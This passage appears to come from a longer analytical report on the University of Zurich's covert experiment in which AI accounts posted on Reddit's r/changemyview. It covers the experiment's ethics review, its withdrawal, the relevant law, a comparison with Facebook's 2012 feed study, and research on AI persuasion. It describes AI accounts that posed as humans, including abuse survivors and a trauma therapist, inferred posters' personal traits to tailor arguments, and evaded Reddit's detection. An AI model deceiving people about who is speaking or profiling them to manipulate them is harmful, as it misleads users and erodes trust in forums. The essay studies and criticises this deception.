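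The committee received the application in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the application covered four studies on AI's potential to reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". One would use AI conversational agents in online forums, including subreddits.

The committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. These were recommendations, and the researchers were responsible for how they acted on them.

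The researchers described the outcome differently. They told the moderators that the university's board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. They also wrote on Reddit that the committee had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. The committee's advice to inform people "as much as possible" suggests that it accepted some limits on disclosure. But the researchers could not follow its advice on platform rules and still run the experiment on the forum as planned, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments and they considered secrecy essential. If the committee had been able to enforce this advice, the researchers would have had to change the design or go elsewhere.

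The researchers also changed the design after the review. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) said that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had pointed the moderators to a provision for group applications, which can cover studies whose details are not yet settled. The moderators thought this provision invited abuse.

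The switch may not have broken the faculty's rules. The September 2025 version of the guide lets researchers register a group of studies for up to four years, on the understanding that their plans will change. They need a new application only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they are responsible for checking this themselves. If the same arrangement applied in 2024, the researchers had to decide for themselves whether the switch required a new application, and the answer depended on which questions about profiling and deception were on the checklist.

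The University of Zurich told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so no Zurich researchers or students were involved while it ran. It concluded that the researchers were responsible. Yet they presented the study under the university's approval number, and the university issued a warning to the principal investigator. This suggests that a researcher can keep using an ethics approval after leaving the job that put them under the committee's authority.

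### From disclosure to withdrawal

The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators on 17 March 2025, as planned. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university. They asked it to prevent publication, apologize, review how the study had been approved, strengthen oversight and commit to having future researchers get moderators' permission. The moderators waited for an answer before informing users, who learned of the experiment on 26 April.

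By then, the committee's chair had replied that the university had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. The chair said the committee would apply stricter scrutiny in future but had no legal power to block publication. The university also argued against blocking it, writing that the project "yields important insights" and that risks such as trauma were minimal.

That position changed the following week. On 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. The university soon told journalists that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. According to Research Live, the researchers offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and permanently stopped using the data. Their decision may have been voluntary, but the timing suggests that publicity and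 the threat of legal action led to it, after the ethics complaint had failed to stop publication.

The results remained available after the withdrawal because Retraction Watch had downloaded the draft and linked to its own copy once the researchers restricted access. Other studies used the released comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis was exempt from ethics review because the comments came from machines and the dataset contained no identifying information about people.

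The university promised a second, more detailed investigation that would also cover its review procedures. As of late 2026, it does not appear to have published the findings, and neither it nor Reddit has announced an outcome of Reddit's demands. The data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. The topics listed in her office's annual report (datenschutz.ch, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*) do not include the experiment, but that does not rule out an unreported inquiry.

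### Rules since the Reddit experiment

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the university's ethics committees would review future studies more rigorously. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences also said its committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments. The September 2025 guide does not mention online communities, though the separate checklist or the committee's everyday practice may cover them.

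The guide's requirements are fairly strict. Participants must agree in writing beforehand. Online, they can do so by clicking on a statement, but merely continuing does not count. After any deception, researchers must debrief participants as soon as data collection ends and explain why they deceived them. If researchers collected data covertly, participants must also give written permission for its use. The Reddit experiment would have failed nearly all of these requirements. The committee also refuses to register studies that have already begun, so a Zurich researcher could not submit a finished experiment for review, the way Cornell's researchers did. The weak points are that the advice is not binding and that researchers still assess their own changes.

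European law has become stricter about undisclosed AI, but it does not settle what researchers may do. The EU's AI Act, which Jaidka and Ahmed cite, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort behaviour and impair informed decisions. The ban took effect in February 2025, while the Zurich accounts were still posting. It applies only where the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, which would be hard to show for most arguments on r/changemyview. From August 2026, the Act as adopted also requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

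The EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Zurich team's posting system might qualify, although the commercial models it used were not built for that purpose. A separate exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act might have applied even though the researchers were based in Switzerland, since it can apply when people in the EU use a system's output. A university committee therefore cannot assume that the law will protect forum users from a covert academic experiment.

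Professional guidelines have changed less. In its statement on the case, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an international network, directed researchers to the Association of Internet Researchers' ethical guidelines, whose third version dates from 2019. The research ethics committee of SIGCHI, a professional association for human-computer interaction research, discussed the experiment in *The Ethics of Consent* (2025) and noted that its field had already examined the use of bots in field experiments and debriefing after large experiments, so the Zurich researchers were not facing entirely new questions. However, researchers do not always seek ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of the studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Most such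 studies analyse existing posts, which carries less risk than intervening in a conversation.

Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its automated detection of inauthentic accounts after the experiment. It has since introduced human verification, but Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit requires this only when it suspects that an account is not human. Such checks would have done little about the 13 Zurich accounts that escaped Reddit's filters, unless the improved filters could recognise them.

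## Whether experiments on unaware users can be justified

Both teams thought the value of their research justified not asking users for consent. Whether it did depends partly on what each team did to the users, and the two experiments were less alike than their shared notoriety suggests.

| | Facebook, 2012 | Zurich, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Facebook, with two Cornell academics | Researchers using a University of Zurich approval number |
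| Did the platform know? | Yes, Facebook owned it | No, neither Reddit nor the moderators knew |
| What users saw | Their usual feed with some emotional posts missing | AI-written arguments from apparently human accounts |
| Omission or false statement | Omission | False statements about who was speaking |
| Personal data | Software scored the wording of posts | A model guessed posters' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics |
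| Told afterwards? | Not individually; the paper appeared in 2014 | The researchers told moderators, who told users |
| Publication | Journal article, with an expression of concern | Withdrawn, though a copy of the draft remains online |

The most important difference is that Facebook left some posts out of users' feeds but showed only genuine ones, while the Zurich researchers posted false claims. A user of r/changemyview might reconsider an opinion about sexual violence because of a survivor's experience that was invented. It also matters that Facebook changed a service it ran and already filtered, while the Zurich researchers posted under false identities in a volunteer-run forum, against its rules.

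Some differences favour the Zurich experiment. The Reddit users had at least invited people to argue with them, whereas Facebook's users had not asked to see fewer positive posts. Facebook also experimented on far more people, who could learn of it only from a journal article more than two years later. The Zurich researchers wrote to the moderators the month they finished.

### Studying what companies already do

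One argument for allowing such experiments is that Facebook constantly changes its feed without asking anyone, so measuring the effect and publishing it should be no worse. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the tendency to find a randomised test of two versions more suspicious than imposing either version on everybody untested the "A/B illusion". Her *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015) describes a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what their peers were saving. If sending the letter to everyone and sending it to no one are both acceptable, sending it to a random half should be acceptable too, and it would show her whether the letter works.

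Meyer applies the same reasoning to Facebook. Some observational studies had suggested that friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, while others had suggested that gloomy posts depressed them. Facebook could carry on without knowing whether either was true, or run an experiment that only it could run. Meyer thinks ignoring the question would have been less respectful.

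*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, that tested whether people think this way. In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, printing safety precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and displaying them on posters scored 4.35, but assigning patients at random to one or the other scored 2.74. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed written comments, 18% of those who read about a randomised test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Neither description mentioned consent.

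Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued in *Experimentation Aversion* that this may not be an illusion. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, each of two desserts is unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%. No participant in the original studies had rated both policies, so for seven of the scenarios they estimated how people would have rated whichever policy each person liked less. The average was 3.44, against 3.48 for the experiment. The hospital scenario was not among the seven, but they objected that only the description of the experiment reveals that the director is withholding one of two available safeguards from each patient.

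*Critical Condition* reports six studies in which people who accepted every policy in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even when it involved deception and no consent. Whether people are averse to experiments themselves is still disputed. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) point out that a later direct replication reproduced the aversion, while six modified versions gave mixed results for reasons that nobody has isolated.

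On either view, the A/B argument works only if each version would be acceptable by itself. It is doubtful whether Facebook's study meets this condition. A feed algorithm may well hide some cheerful posts as a by-product, but many users would presumably object if Facebook deliberately hid up to 90% of them from everyone. The Zurich experiment clearly doesn't meet the condition, because hardly anyone would accept AI accounts posing as abuse survivors throughout a forum. Meyer herself says that some practices are off-limits. If Facebook tried to swing an election through its feed, it should stop rather than test how well it worked.

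Her argument also does not extend to outsiders like the Zurich team. She defends low-risk tests of an organisation's own practices on its continuing users or employees, who stand to benefit from the results. She excludes "transient passers-by" and research on unrelated scientific questions. The Zurich researchers had no existing practice on r/changemyview to evaluate. They might reply that hostile operators probably run similar AI accounts already, so users would benefit from knowing how persuasive those accounts are. That suggests the research is valuable, but these particular deceptions would not have happened without the experiment.

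Meyer only partly defends even the Facebook study, because she thinks Facebook and Cornell should have voluntarily sought ethics review and debriefed users. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) objects to experiments that have neither consent nor institutional oversight. He and Meyer disagree about consent but much less about oversight, because Meyer also opposes letting researchers decide for themselves whether a secret experiment is low-risk.

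### Harm, and deception without harm

The University of Zurich called the risks minimal and passed on the researchers' view that the bot "did little harm". Facebook could point to average effects of at most 0.02 standard deviations, but such a small average does not rule out larger effects on a few people. If 1% of users in a treated group of 155,000, or about 1,550 people, had shifted by two standard deviations and everyone else not at all, the average shift would still be 0.02. There is no evidence that this happened.

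The Zurich researchers did not survey users, so they had little basis for estimating harm. The information scientist Casey Fiesler wrote in a Bluesky post quoted by Retraction Watch that manipulating people through deception was not "low risk" and that users' reactions showed it had caused harm. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that the study was probably no longer low-risk once an AI posed as a trauma therapist, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life.

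Some of the harm was to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots and, if they did not, whether the forum could serve its purpose. The researchers had always planned to disclose the experiment, so the loss of trust was a foreseeable consequence of their design, even if the disclosure was what directly caused it. That trust may already have been misplaced, and users are better off knowing that AI accounts can escape detection for months. But the small number of comments does not limit the damage much, because someone who learns that a convincing commenter was a bot has reason to doubt other commenters too.

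Experiments on unaware users may also harm other researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that earlier scandals, including the Facebook study, gave companies a reason to restrict independent research while continuing their own experiments on users.

Harm is not the only objection to experimenting on unaware users. If a user never heard about the experiment, enjoyed the exchange and came away with a better-informed opinion, the researchers would still have misled that user about who was speaking, for purposes the user didn't know. The Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told The Washington Post that informed consent "underpins respect for persons and supports individual autonomy", which is a reason to seek it even when nobody gets hurt. The moderator Logan MacGregor said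 the experiment left him feeling violated, although he believed the researchers meant well.

Like the Zurich experiment, Facebook's study gave people no choice about taking part, but it misled them less. A Facebook user might have wrongly concluded that a friend had no good news, but could have found out otherwise by visiting the friend's page. Reddit users who read an invented survivor's story had no similar way to check it.

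Kerasidou accepts that deception can be justifiable when research has high social value. A defence of the Zurich experiment therefore has to show that the knowledge was important and that the researchers could not have obtained it with less deception.

### Whether the researchers needed secrecy

The Zurich researchers justified secrecy by arguing that people who have consented know someone may try to persuade them. This argument makes sense for covert propaganda but does not fit r/changemyview very well, because the forum's users ask others to try to persuade them. The users were unaware only that an AI was writing and that researchers were studying them.

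Researchers can get people's consent to take part in a study without telling them whether they will be talking to an AI. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gave informed consent and learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers explained the purpose and risks beforehand and revealed at the end whether each persuader had been human or AI.

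Studies whose participants consented have also answered most of the Zurich team's questions, with far more data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with a control group's.

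In the larger study, personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of about 8.5, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations made no significant difference, but having another model pick the most promising of at least 12 drafts added 2.3 points. The Zurich experiment used all three techniques but could not determine whether personalisation helped. When participants in the larger study were contacted again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

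Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than random laypeople did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. At follow-up, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, while its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

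These experiments cannot fully replace a field study. The participants had volunteered, most were paid about £12 an hour, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a forum user can stop reading a comment after one line. The AI's advantage might also be smaller on a forum, where people can take as long as they like over a reply. In the experiments, the AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

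OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of discussions from r/changemyview, without posting anything to the forum. According to Alpert and Adams, it recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. This allows researchers to compare human and AI replies to the same post, but the testers were judging arguments about other people's opinions, and someone can find an argument persuasive without giving up a belief of their own.

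The remaining justification for the Zurich experiment is quite narrow. It could show how undisclosed AI comments fare among people who have not signed up for a study, and whether a platform detects them. Both are useful to know, but the experiment measured the first poorly because it relied on deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, and lost more than half of its posts. The researchers could have tested detection without having the AI pose as rape survivors.

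The case for keeping Facebook's study secret depends on how much the results would have changed if users had known about it. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X shows that researchers can reorder a live feed with consent and still measure changes in emotion, although knowing about the reordering could have affected the volunteers' answers.

### Whether to publish the results

Refusing to publish a finished experiment does not undo it, and the University of Zurich at first thought the insights were too important to suppress. The CMV Mod Team replied that publication would encourage further intrusion and that researchers need a disincentive to violate communities. Academic careers depend on publications, so withholding one penalizes the researchers. This may be the only penalty available when an ethics committee's advice is not binding, as in Zurich.

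The knowledge that would be lost without the experiment also has to be valuable, and the moderators doubted that it was. They said that the mixture of models made the findings hard to trust, and that even a well-designed study run this way would have been unethical.

Withholding the paper made its findings harder to check. In August 2025, after the withdrawal, Horizons repeated the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Without the full data, others cannot check how much the deleted posts inflated that figure or whether comments written under false identities won more deltas. Facebook's critics, by contrast, could examine the statistics in a published paper.

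The released comments recovered some of the lost evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed defended analysing them by arguing that ignoring such deployments leaves people debating AI persuasion in the abstract. Their work gave the original researchers no publication, so it did not reward the intrusion in the way the moderators feared. But the archive lacks the experimental conditions, so researchers can use it to study how the AI argued but not to determine which version worked best. A fuller release to independent researchers could have preserved more of the evidence without giving the original team a paper, although it would have had to protect the users the team had profiled.

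### Less deceptive designs

The simplest change would have been to ask the moderators for permission. Hurst compares them to school administrators, whose permission researchers need before approaching anyone in the school. The moderators of r/changemyview say they are happy to help researchers who contact them first, but that they would have refused this experiment. The likelihood of a refusal does not seem to excuse researchers from asking.

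Moderators are not elected, and their permission cannot replace each user's consent, but users may still want them to decide which research to allow. Retraction Watch reported that after researchers studied posts on r/schizophrenia without the required permission, the moderators polled the community, which kept the approval rule. The moderators also created a tag for users who wanted to opt out of research, but nobody used it and they removed it. Opt-outs may therefore offer little protection if people do not know about them or do not bother to use them.

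Researchers could also recruit a volunteer pool, like the one suggested earlier for Facebook, of forum users who agree in advance to unspecified deception at some point in the following months. These volunteers would be less alert than people in a one-off survey, and researchers could exclude those with relevant traumas. But their consent would not cover bystanders, since anyone can read a public thread. A private or purpose-built forum would avoid this. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends study websites for potentially deceptive experiments, because researchers can obtain consent there or debrief everyone at the end. But people may behave differently on a site with no history or regulars.

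If researchers cannot ask for consent beforehand, they can debrief people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required this as well as the moderators' permission. Debriefing gives users some control over their data, but it comes too late to spare them the deception. Withdrawals can also bias the results if the angriest users, who may also be the least persuaded, are the most likely to withdraw. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim, so a committee would have to ask specifically what the AI may claim about itself.

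Researchers can also leave users unaware of an experiment without deceiving them about who is speaking. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* compared messages encouraging Covid-19 vaccination on Meta's platforms in six countries, measuring clicks on links to vaccine sign-up sites. The ethics board allowed the study to go ahead without consent because the researchers saw only aggregate data. That reasoning concerns privacy more than manipulation, but the messages were advertisements from a named page, so people could see that someone was trying to influence them.

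The Zurich team could have come close to this by labelling its comments as AI-written, which the forum's rules allowed. Some users would probably have ignored the comments or argued about the label, but according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, research so far has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. A labelled experiment could have tested the arguments on people who knew an AI had written them, though it could not have shown how persuasive an AI is when it poses as a person.
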